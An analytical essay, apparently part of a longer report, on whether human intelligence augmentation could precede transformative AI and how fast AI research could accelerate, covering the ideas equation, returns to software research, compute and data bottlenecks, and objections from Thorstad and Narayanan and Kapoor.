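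Neither finding shows how many more discoveries people would make with an extra 10 or 50 IQ points. Productive scientists may also be more persistent, work on better problems or have better colleagues, and selecting embryos for IQ would not necessarily give the resulting children any of these advantages. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century without a matching acceleration in economic growth. This is weak evidence about the effect of higher intelligence, because the gains may partly reflect familiarity with tests. Still, an average rise of 3.6 points equals only about twelve years of that trend.

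Expertise also depends on practice with good feedback. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarises research on which professions develop real skill. Mathematicians, physicists and chess masters develop it because their problems have stable rules and they can find out when they are wrong, while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers often fail to. Greater intelligence should therefore speed up mathematics and computer science, which AI companies need a lot of, more reliably than long-range political judgement, which much of protective preparation needs.

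### Faster AI or better preparation?

Smarter people could shorten the time to transformative AI by helping to build it. They could also find better ways to make it safe, or persuade others to wait. The net effect depends on which kind of work they speed up more.

tsvibt, in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, sets out how augmentation could make things worse. Theoretical AI research depends heavily on difficult new ideas, so it would benefit more than most work. It is also hard to regulate, since people can do it with ordinary computers and conversation. The large training runs of AI companies depend less on new ideas, but the companies have the money to hire the cleverest graduates. Regulation depends more on explanation and negotiation, and on officials who are already adults. A cleverer generation of scientists might therefore outpace the people trying to regulate them.

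*New Paper*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises a similar worry about iterated embryo selection. Building AI may be easier to divide among many people than making it safe, in which case more able researchers would help AI development more than safety. But a much smarter population might also be wiser about AI. The post leaves open which effect would be larger.

Benson-Tilsen nevertheless expects augmentation to reduce the danger. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) argues that good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones. A surgeon has to know exactly where to cut, while anyone can injure a patient. AI developers can learn by trial and error how to make a system powerful, but they might not get a second attempt if a powerful system turned against people. Succeeding on the first attempt requires theory and foresight, where intelligence should help most.

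This is a good reason to want smarter safety researchers. But the research on expertise makes it less reassuring, because a problem that allows only one attempt provides very little feedback. Brilliant people could develop an elegant theory of safe AI and have no way to discover its mistake in time. They might do better if they could test parts of the problem separately or prove them mathematically.

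tsvibt also uses a reversal test, a form of argument that Bostrom helped to develop. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence happened to be the safest, so raising it is probably good. The weak point is the first step. A less intelligent population would presumably develop AI more slowly, and someone who thinks that society mainly needs time could accept that this would lower the risk from AI, while having plenty of other reasons to oppose it.

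Timing also matters, and augmentation looks much better after a slowdown in AI than as a substitute for one. If augmented researchers arrived while AI companies were racing, many would probably join the race, as many able people do now. More of their effort could go into safety if strict limits on AI development were already in force.

### Augmenting people first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, thinks people should do that. As tsvibt describes the plan, the world would first delay superhuman AI, and much smarter people would then work out how to give it safe goals. The argument is based on the assumptions that building superhuman AI with present knowledge would kill everyone and that today's researchers are unlikely to solve the problem in time. If either assumption is wrong, there is much less reason to wait for smarter people.

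The plan has some advantages over asking AI to solve the problem. An augmented person would still have a human brain and upbringing, and could not make a million copies of themselves overnight. tsvibt wants many people about seven standard deviations above average in intelligence, which happens by chance in about one in a trillion births. He advises against going further because of the risks of changing how people develop. Medicine, energy research and other fields would benefit as well, which might weaken the case for hurrying AI, though probably only slightly while companies expect to earn fortunes from it.

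Children never consent to their genes, but a laboratory that produced people to solve a particular problem would be making a more deliberate choice on their behalf. tsvibt replies that designers could also select for exceptional health and sanity. This would make the choice kinder, but the children would still have every right to pursue other careers, and some would surely become musicians instead of AI safety researchers.

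Even the weak version raises concerns about inequality. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, notes that some families are buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, criticises screening companies for pushing parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. Public funding could widen access, but it might also increase the pressure on parents who would rather not choose. tsvibt accepts that society would have a strong claim to equal access, which would prevent anyone from reserving the technology for the children of careful safety researchers.

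The plan's greatest difficulty is the length of the delay. Suppose the technology takes ten years and the children need another 25. An international limit on AI with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have a 49% chance of lasting those 35 years. If the yearly chance of collapse were 5%, that would fall to 17%. Developing the technology a year sooner would help the plan as much as making the limit last a year longer, so the plan's supporters have a reason to start the biological research before any limit exists.

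## How much could AI researchers shorten the interval?

Human-level AI could start work at an AI laboratory on the day it arrived, whereas a child conceived today could not join one for about 25 years. AI research is cognitive work, and a company could run many copies of the same system. If the copies made AI better at research, progress would speed up further. This feedback might let them do many years of software research in a few months, or it might fade as improvements became harder to find.

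### From human-level AI to superintelligence

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and he called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He expected that machine to be built by 2000.

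Good's argument begins with a machine that is already far above human level. Chalmers added the steps that lead there. He argued that if human-level AI exists, AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon after, and AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse will follow soon after that. He used "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable, so his argument is compatible with a wait of three years or of fifty.

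Getting past human level requires a method of building AI that people can easily improve. Chalmers points out that human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce cleverer babies. Making a brain emulation more accurate would likewise only make it more like the original person. Today's AI comes from machine learning, which companies improve all the time, so this requirement seems likely to be met.

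The step from there to superintelligence depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system that is 10% more intelligent can build a successor that is 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, the gains compound without limit. But if the gains halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain would be only 21%, even after infinitely many generations.

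The argument requires only a skill that helps a system build successors with more of that skill, not a single quantity called intelligence. Programming might be such a skill. Other abilities would then improve only as far as they correlate with programming ability. Scientific ability might, but Chalmers is less sure about wisdom, so the same process might not produce good advice about how to handle it.

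Hanson, in *When Is “Soon”?*, objects that calling a development "soon" means little without a comparison. A person who will "soon" die of cancer wants to know whether that will happen before somebody finds a cure, or before their children grow up. The interval also has to be compared with something. Two years is very short if a good law takes five years to write, but comfortable if AI advisers help legislators write it in five months.

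### When does progress run away?

If AI does all the AI research, progress could accelerate because AI keeps improving its own software, even if the amount of computer hardware stays the same. This is called a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote, explains the condition for this with a simple example.

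One AI system writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough improvements to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two systems, which together write two papers a month. The pace after that depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

| Outcome | Papers needed for each doubling | Months needed for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Progress fizzles out | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
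| Progress stays steady | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Progress explodes | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but progress still accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before, because the number of researchers has doubled in the meantime. In the bottom row, the total time never exceeds eight months, however many doublings are included, so the example, taken literally, implies infinite efficiency after eight months.

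The ideas equation gives the same condition in general form. Let *A* now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power. If *C* is the computing power available, the research labour *L* is C × A. Putting that into the equation gives

dA/dt = d × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = k × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

The constant *k* combines the terms that do not change. λ raises the exponent *r* because better software supplies more researchers, and β lowers it because ideas get harder to find. If *r* is 1, efficiency grows exponentially. If *r* is below 1, the percentage growth rate of efficiency keeps falling. If *r* is above 1, that rate keeps rising, and efficiency reaches infinity in a finite time.

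To turn this into years, one needs a starting rate. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given quality about threefold a year. If efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate *g*, the time it takes to reach *G* is

t = (G^(1−r) − 1) / ((1 − r) × g)

For threefold growth a year, *g* is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. (When *r* is exactly 1, the formula becomes ln G / g.)

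| *r* | Time to a tenfold gain | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 0.8 | 2.7 years | 13.6 years |
| −1 | 45 years | 455,000 years |

The bottom row uses the whole-economy values from the discussion of population, λ = 1 and β = 3. If software research were like that, AI researchers working on fixed hardware would soon make almost no progress. Varying the exponent between 0.8 and 1.2 changes the result by only a year for a tenfold gain, but by ten years for a thousandfold gain.

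The starting rate matters just as much. Human researchers achieved the threefold rate, and AI could supply far more labour than they do. The hardware used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Forethought expected this number to rise to many millions within a few years. As a rough guess, the extra labour might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months.

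If the first doubling took one month, every time in the table would shrink by a factor of about 7.6. A thousandfold gain would take 5 months when *r* is 1.2, 10 months when it is 1, and 21 or 22 months when it is 0.8. Progress that started this fast but slowed down (*r* = 0.8) would therefore reach a thousandfold gain sooner than progress that started at today's pace and sped up (*r* = 1.2).

However, the copies may do less work than their number suggests. The first AI able to do all AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Forethought expects the required thinking time to fall quickly, but progress might be modest when human-level AI first arrives.

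Davidson and Epoch AI use *r* for the ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research, rather than for the exponent. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the exponent is 1.2 and the returns are 1.25. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2, the exponent is still 1.2 but the returns are 2. The exponent and the returns both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. From here on, "returns" means λ/β and *r* means the exponent.

### Can progress become infinite?

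A formula for efficiency that reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity, must stop being accurate before then. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for a singularity, although models of AI progress have often implied otherwise. He also shows that a great deal depends on how long each round of improvement takes.

The implication comes from using a power of *A* in the equation. Ord considers a slightly different one:

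dA/dt = A × log A

Here the logarithm of *A*, and so its number of digits, grows exponentially. *A* itself grows far faster than exponentially but is finite on every date. This could happen if each AI researcher's productivity grew in proportion to the logarithm of the research community's size.

Ord gives a general test. If the speed of progress is some function f(A), each small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

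t\* = ∫ dA/f(A)

The total is finite if f(A) is A², but infinite if f(A) is A log A, so in that case the singularity never arrives. Only a narrow range of functions grow faster than *A* but too slowly for a singularity, and Ord says they would be little more than an interesting footnote if improvement were continuous.

The process moves in steps, though, because a laboratory has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them if they are 30 metres apart, so the volume rises in steps. Listeners may not notice such short steps, but those in AI research can last months.

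If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, even one second, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so a singularity is impossible no matter how much each generation improves on the last. A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. The gains must also add up to more than any fixed limit, but that is a much weaker requirement, which adding the same small amount in every generation would satisfy.

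In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a case in which an endless series of improvements takes a finite time. If AI takes two years to double the speed of computers, and then runs on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continues forever, the total is four years. The total is not always finite when generations get shorter. Generation times of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on approach zero, but their sum grows without limit.

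To see how much this matters, take *r* = 1.2 and the threefold starting rate again, but suppose that improvements take effect only when a new model is ready, once every three months. The first new model is 32% more efficient than its predecessor, and the percentage rises with each later model.

| Time | Efficiency if improvement is continuous | Efficiency with three-month generations |
|---|---|---|
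| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 2 years | 18 | 14 |
| 3 years | 220 | 98 |
| 4 years | 38,000 | 1,400 |
| 5 years | Already infinite | 89,000 |

The continuous version reaches infinity after about four and a half years, while the stepped version never does. Ord's result is an important correction to the theory, but the steps delay the first thousandfold gain only from 3.4 years to 4, which adds little time to prepare for it.

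Generation times vary widely. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades to design, while a better way of training models might take months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but such improvements would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same. Ord thinks it very unlikely that all the necessary steps can become arbitrarily short.

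He therefore expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to go through several phases. Growth speeds up while AI replaces people and cuts the generation time. Once that time reaches its minimum, growth might settle into a very fast exponential. Eventually growth levels off, perhaps well below the limits of physics, because even the best possible neural network might be far from the best possible algorithm, or because the training data lacks some kinds of knowledge.

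These phases would be difficult to tell apart from inside. If an AI's abilities grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but that pattern would never lead to a singularity. No finite run of data can show whether one is coming. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least let outsiders see whether the cycle was getting shorter.

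### Measuring the returns to software research

In *New report* (2013), Yudkowsky identified the returns on reinvested thinking as the main issue. He wanted each side to state its assumptions about those returns precisely enough that past evidence could prove them wrong. Researchers at Epoch AI have since tried to measure the returns.

The simplest way to estimate the returns to research is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the research input. American productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research input grew by 5.15%, so the returns were about 0.27. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used more elaborate statistical methods and also applied them to software. The table gives central estimates from their work, some as Forethought reports them.

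| Field | What improved | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | Productivity | 0.25 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | Computing needed for a given playing strength | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | Efficiency of programs that solve certain planning problems | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Computing needed for training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of experience needed for training | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability | Efficiency of programs that solve certain logic puzzles | 3.5 |

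The best data come from the chess engine Stockfish. Its developers estimate how much each update improves its play, and they record how many tests they run on proposed changes, which is used to measure research input. The estimated returns to software research are below 1, but the standard error is 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives this estimate the most weight and calls it weak evidence against runaway growth.

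For each of the other four kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues effectively had one data point, an average rate of improvement that they compared with the number of people publishing in the field. The 90% range for computer vision runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The equation also depends on how much less compute it takes to *run* AI researchers, whereas the computer vision figure is about the compute used for training, and the reinforcement learning figure is about how much experience a system needs.

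Even plentiful data may not be enough to separate λ from β. American productivity and research input both rose so steadily that 67 years of figures contain about as much information for this purpose as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that the research they counted had no effect on productivity. That is hard to believe, and the result is probably due more to the limits of the data than to research being ineffective.

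*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, adds an estimate for language models, using the number of published papers as the research input. Their central estimate of returns is above 1 and higher than the one for computer vision. But counting only papers on language leaves out a lot of relevant work. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a technique that owes much to research on images. Including research from slower-growing fields would raise the estimated returns.

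They also tried OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025 as the input. The growth rates of these inputs imply returns of about 0.96, almost at the threshold. But all these estimates treat research labour as enough by itself, and AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill apply a standard correction for this, dividing the returns by three, which puts their central estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models below 1.

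The correction depends heavily on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. The estimates make a software intelligence explosion look slightly more likely than not before the correction, and less likely than not after it. Neither conclusion is secure, because the equation comes from economies where research grows by a few percent a year, and here it has to describe research labour growing by many powers of ten.

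The equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, for instance. It implies that enough researchers could make almost any amount of progress in five minutes, even though some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once won a game against a team of people from all over the world, which Yudkowsky treats as evidence that human thinking combines poorly. AI copies might coordinate better than a crowd of chess players, but nobody has tested this with a million copies.

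Another weakness is that *A* counts researchers but does not account for how clever they are. Even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely hold a conversation, would not achieve much. Cleverer AI researchers might achieve far more than a larger number of ordinary ones, which would raise the returns. But intelligence has probably grown more slowly than efficiency, which would lower them.

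Ho and Whitfill would rather run new experiments than analyze existing data further. A laboratory could give groups of researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare how much they discover. It could also check whether improvements found in small models still work in large ones. If they do, AI researchers could make progress with cheap experiments. The largest tests would cost as much as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run them.

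### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that an intelligence explosion is very unlikely. He disputes the claim that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by several powers of ten. Such an extraordinary claim needs many good reasons, and he thinks its supporters have offered very few.

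His main objection is that ideas get harder to find as the easy discoveries are made, and AI researchers would face the same problem. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research in today's money produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years (Moore's law) took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

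Forethought's example already includes this effect, since each doubling takes more papers than the last even in the explosion. The outcome depends on whether research gets harder faster than the supply of researchers grows. Thorstad's own example of Moore's law fits poorly with his argument here. Chips went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives returns of about 5, far above the threshold. Critics dispute this measure of research effort, and making chips also takes factories, so the example doesn't prove that AI could improve itself. But returns can be very high even when research productivity falls eighteenfold.

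Thorstad is more convincing when he asks for evidence that acceleration would last. Chalmers argued that a small difference in ability can lead to a large difference in results, because Alan Turing helped invent the computer and the average person did not. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Many people may also have been more intelligent than Turing without designing anything similar. Ord's mathematics supports the general point, since high returns over one stretch don't show what returns will be later.

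He also criticises a model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which AI doubles in intelligence after 7.5 months and becomes infinitely intelligent after 18. Bostrom assumed that computers had improved exponentially with roughly constant effort, and inferred that improvement gets easier as systems get better. The eighteenfold rise in effort shows that the assumption was wrong, at least for chips. But explosions in the ideas equation can happen even while improvement is getting harder.

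Another objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers don't seem to have become 33 million times as intelligent. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasting.

Chess ratings are a poor example because the scale is logarithmic. As Ord explains, a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The weather is a better example. Still, the ideas equation does not require a measure of machine intelligence. If software becomes a thousand times as efficient, the same hardware can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, and research labour can be meaningfully quantified even if intelligence cannot.

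Thorstad adds that one slow step can hold up a whole process. If AI makes nine-tenths of a job almost instant but the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the job gets only ten times faster. Energy, materials and the size of atoms also impose limits. He is surely right that some limit will end any explosion. But a tenfold speed-up would still turn a decade of research into a year, and Ord considers even that potentially dangerous.

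So the interval could still be short even if Thorstad is right about the explosion. Forethought gives an example in which returns are only 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency still grows about thirtyfold in the first ten months. A thousandfold gain would take 4.4 years.

### Research outside AI

Better AI software shortens the main interval only if AI researchers also speed up medicine, energy, robotics and the other technologies that people would notice. That speedup doesn't require a software intelligence explosion, because hardware is growing too.

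Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI's capacity for research grows about 25-fold. AI's capacity grows this fast because each year the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. The paper argues that if these trends last until AI matches the total human research effort, AI would drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

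The ideas equation gives an even shorter time. Suppose AI's research effort starts equal to that of all human researchers and keeps growing 25-fold a year. If λ is 1, AI would do as much research in 2.6 years as people would have done in the next hundred. If λ is 1/2, so that AI researchers duplicate much of one another's work, it would take 3.9 years. The value of β makes no difference, because AI and people would be looking for the same ideas.

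By that calculation, the interval would be far shorter than the 8 to 16 years the surveys suggested if a shortage of researchers were the only constraint. But the calculation assumes that research consists only of thinking. Forethought expects the greatest acceleration in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and much less in particle physics or drug development, where researchers have to wait for slow or expensive experiments.

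## What could make the interval last decades?

More thinking cannot simply replace experiments or several other things that progress depends on. Some obstacles would slow AI research itself, because tests of new models use scarce computing power, and it takes time to produce chips, power stations and training data. Others would delay AI's effects even as it became more capable, since somebody still has to run clinical trials, build factories, satisfy regulators and reorganise companies. Most of these obstacles have plausible workarounds, but some could still add decades.

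### Can more researchers make up for too few computers?

Suppose an AI company has a hundred researchers and enough computing power for a hundred experiments a week. It then gains the equivalent of a hundred thousand researchers, but no more computing power. If every idea needs a full-sized test, most of the new researchers will spend their time waiting. They will be much more useful if they can tell in advance which ideas are worth testing, or learn as much from a small experiment as others learn from a large one.

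Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity between labour and computing is 2, and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a cost-minimising company will use about 2% more computing per researcher. Either input can largely replace the other when the elasticity is above 1, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits what the company can do with the more plentiful one.

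When labour *L* and computing *K* count equally, the usual formula for total research effort *F* is

F = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity. Suppose *L* and *K* both start at 1 and *K* stays there. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 2L/(L + 1). This stays below 2 however large *L* gets, so adding labour can never quite double the pace of research. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K, and a thousand times the labour gives about 32 times the pace.

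| Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson recounts how Epoch AI argued against such an explosion using an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI thought a similar value in AI research would stop the explosion before software became even ten times as efficient. Davidson calculates that such a value would limit software progress to about six times today's speed (the post's table gives five because of rounding). But a researcher short of computers can at least choose experiments more carefully, while a factory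 worker without a machine can do very little.

Computing power also keeps growing. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and AI supplies practically unlimited labour, so that research goes twice as fast and speeds up further only as computing power grows. Suppose also that software efficiency had been tripling every year and that the returns to research are 1.

| Computing power for research | Time to a tenfold gain in software efficiency | Time to a thousandfold gain |
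|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.3-fold a year | 1.5 years | 5 years |
| Grows 1.5-fold a year | 2.4 years | 13 years |
| Stays constant | 4.1 years | 455 years |

The top row uses the recent growth of the world's AI computing capacity. The middle row uses the rate at which better hardware alone has increased computing power per dollar. So progress could still be quite fast even if a shortage of computing power prevented an explosion. A thousandfold gain would take decades only if computing power almost stopped growing.

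People could also be a bottleneck if human-level AI could do nearly all research tasks but not all of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all have to be done, with an elasticity of substitution below 1 between them. Better software can supply more AI workers or reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. Suppose the elasticity in a model like this is 0.5, AI labour is unlimited, and everyone moves to the tasks that only people can do. Research then becomes at most four times as fast if those are half of all tasks, and at most 400 times as fast if they are 5%. A few remaining human tasks are therefore less of a concern than a shortage of computers.

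### Attempts to measure the elasticity

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked at how four AI companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to researchers. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Whitfill and Wu got two contradictory answers. When they measured computing in ordinary units, the elasticity was 2.58. Computing had become much cheaper and companies had bought far more of it per employee, so it looked like a good substitute for labour. But the largest models had also become much larger, so an experiment close to the size of the best current model had become more expensive. When they counted these near-frontier experiments instead, the elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate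 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

With fixed computing power and an elasticity below 1, a software intelligence explosion requires ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires only that the returns to research exceed 1.

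Neither number deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs took 10%. An error of that size would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant. But a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, which makes a result near zero likely whatever the true value is.

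The near-zero estimate also fits badly with the history of AI. If the number of near-frontier experiments had stayed constant for a decade and extra researchers could not replace them, total research effort would have been flat. But software efficiency roughly tripled every year, which would mean that ideas were not getting harder to find. More likely, researchers found ways to learn more from each experiment.

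Whitfill and Wu point out that if a company can learn from experiments a thousandth of the full size, it can run a thousand times as many. It could also stop enlarging its biggest models for a while and use the same computers to run more tests close to the frontier.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the evidence on the elasticity inconclusive and try to avoid needing it by asking how much each improvement in AI speeds up AI research, whatever the reason. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Raising that score by one point takes about 15% more effective compute. With returns to research of 1, AI progress can therefore accelerate without extra labour or computing only if each point makes research at least 15% more productive.

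Anthropic's best model gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and some of the company's engineers said that AI had made them four times as productive. That is a productivity gain of 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably exaggerated, so the true figure may be lower, but they also think it is rising. The figure is for AI that helps human researchers, so it is weak evidence about a laboratory where AI does nearly all the work.

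A cheaper way to estimate the elasticity would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this as an alternative to experiments that give teams random amounts of each. Managers' guesses would be imprecise, but they might still be more informative than 27 observations that depend on an assumed ratio.

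### Algorithms that need larger computers

Past gains in software may have depended on growing computing power in another way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which improves large models much more than small ones. Crediting all of that improvement to better software would exaggerate how far software could progress on fixed hardware.

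Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computing power for training, and suppose a model's capability is T × min(A, T). If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable. Raising *A* from 100 to a million adds nothing until the company gets more computing power.

But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they expected to have large computers. If hardware stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that use existing hardware better, though nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

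### Chips, electricity and money

Chip factories and large power stations take years to build. AI can improve the designs and plan the construction, but physical steps such as letting concrete set still take time. Genewein and colleagues add that memory and the connections between chips may limit how much of the extra computing power is useful, because large models can spend more time moving data than calculating.

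Money could run out sooner than either chips or electricity. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, an industry spending 1% of world output would need all of it in five years. Growth in spending has to slow well before then unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. If investment levelled off, better hardware would still increase the computing power each dollar buys by about half every year, as in the middle row of the table above.

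Local opposition already constrains data-centre construction. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects because of it in the first three months of 2026, and have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*.

The reply is that revenue from capable AI can fund its expansion. The revenue of leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year, although investors still fund most of their spending. Human-level AI would presumably be worth far more to customers than today's models. Cunningham and colleagues show that a loop in which better AI raises revenue, which buys more computing power to improve AI further, can sustain acceleration even if software improvements alone cannot. This loop is slower than rewriting software because each cycle requires physical construction.

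### Training data

Models are already growing faster than the supply of new human writing. They can produce their own training data, but in experiments, models trained carelessly on their own output stopped improving or got worse. Genewein and colleagues still expect a shortage of data to slow progress rather than stop it. A model that spends longer on a problem can often improve on its first answer, and the next model can learn from the better answer. The game-playing program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess this way, without any human games to copy.

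If this works generally, a company can use computing power to make data. Suppose making data took nine-tenths of its effective compute, leaving a tenth for everything else. Since effective compute grows about tenfold a year, that would set the company back by roughly one year. The delay could be far longer in subjects where a model cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Experiments and factories

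Even superintelligent AI might have to wait for results from the physical world. Genewein and colleagues mention the speed of chemical reactions, the time it takes to move heavy objects, and the difficulty of simulating living things accurately. Better reasoning can reduce the number of drug trials, but it can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

Forethought models research outside AI as a combination of thinking and physical inputs, such as laboratories. It gives thinking a weight of 0.7 because wages and other labour costs make up about 70% of American research spending. Its formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so a thousand times as much thinking with the same laboratories makes research about 126 times as fast. A century of research at today's pace would then take less than ten months.

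If the elasticity is 0.5 instead, with the same weights, even unlimited thinking makes research only 3.3 times as fast, so the century of research takes 30 years. Any further speedup then depends on how quickly AI and robots can build more laboratories and equipment.

| Time for physical research capacity to double | Time to do a century of research |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 years |
| 5 years | 12 years |
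| 20 years | 21 years |
| Never doubles | 30 years |

Physical capacity could grow quickly if robots built factories that made more robots. Forethought expects rapid technological progress to lead to an "industrial explosion" of this kind. The first doublings would probably be slow, since people and existing factories would have to make the first robots. Forethought also allows for fixed delays of a few years before extra research effort produces new technology, and argues that these would postpone but not prevent a century's worth of progress within a decade. That is right if the delay happens once, but if each new technology depends on the results of the last and needs a three-year trial, ten in a row would take thirty years.

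Faster AI research might also have little effect on other fields. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at tasks with quick, reliable checks, such as mathematics and software. AI could become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient without getting much better at running a hospital.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however fast AI research goes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call it "normal" because they think people will have to turn its abilities into useful products, and organisations will have to change before those products make much difference.

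"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes four stages in the spread of a new technology. Researchers invent a method, companies develop products that use it, individuals and firms decide to adopt the products, and use gradually spreads through society. The later stages often require new habits, new kinds of organisation and new laws. A breakthrough in the laboratory speeds up only the first stage.

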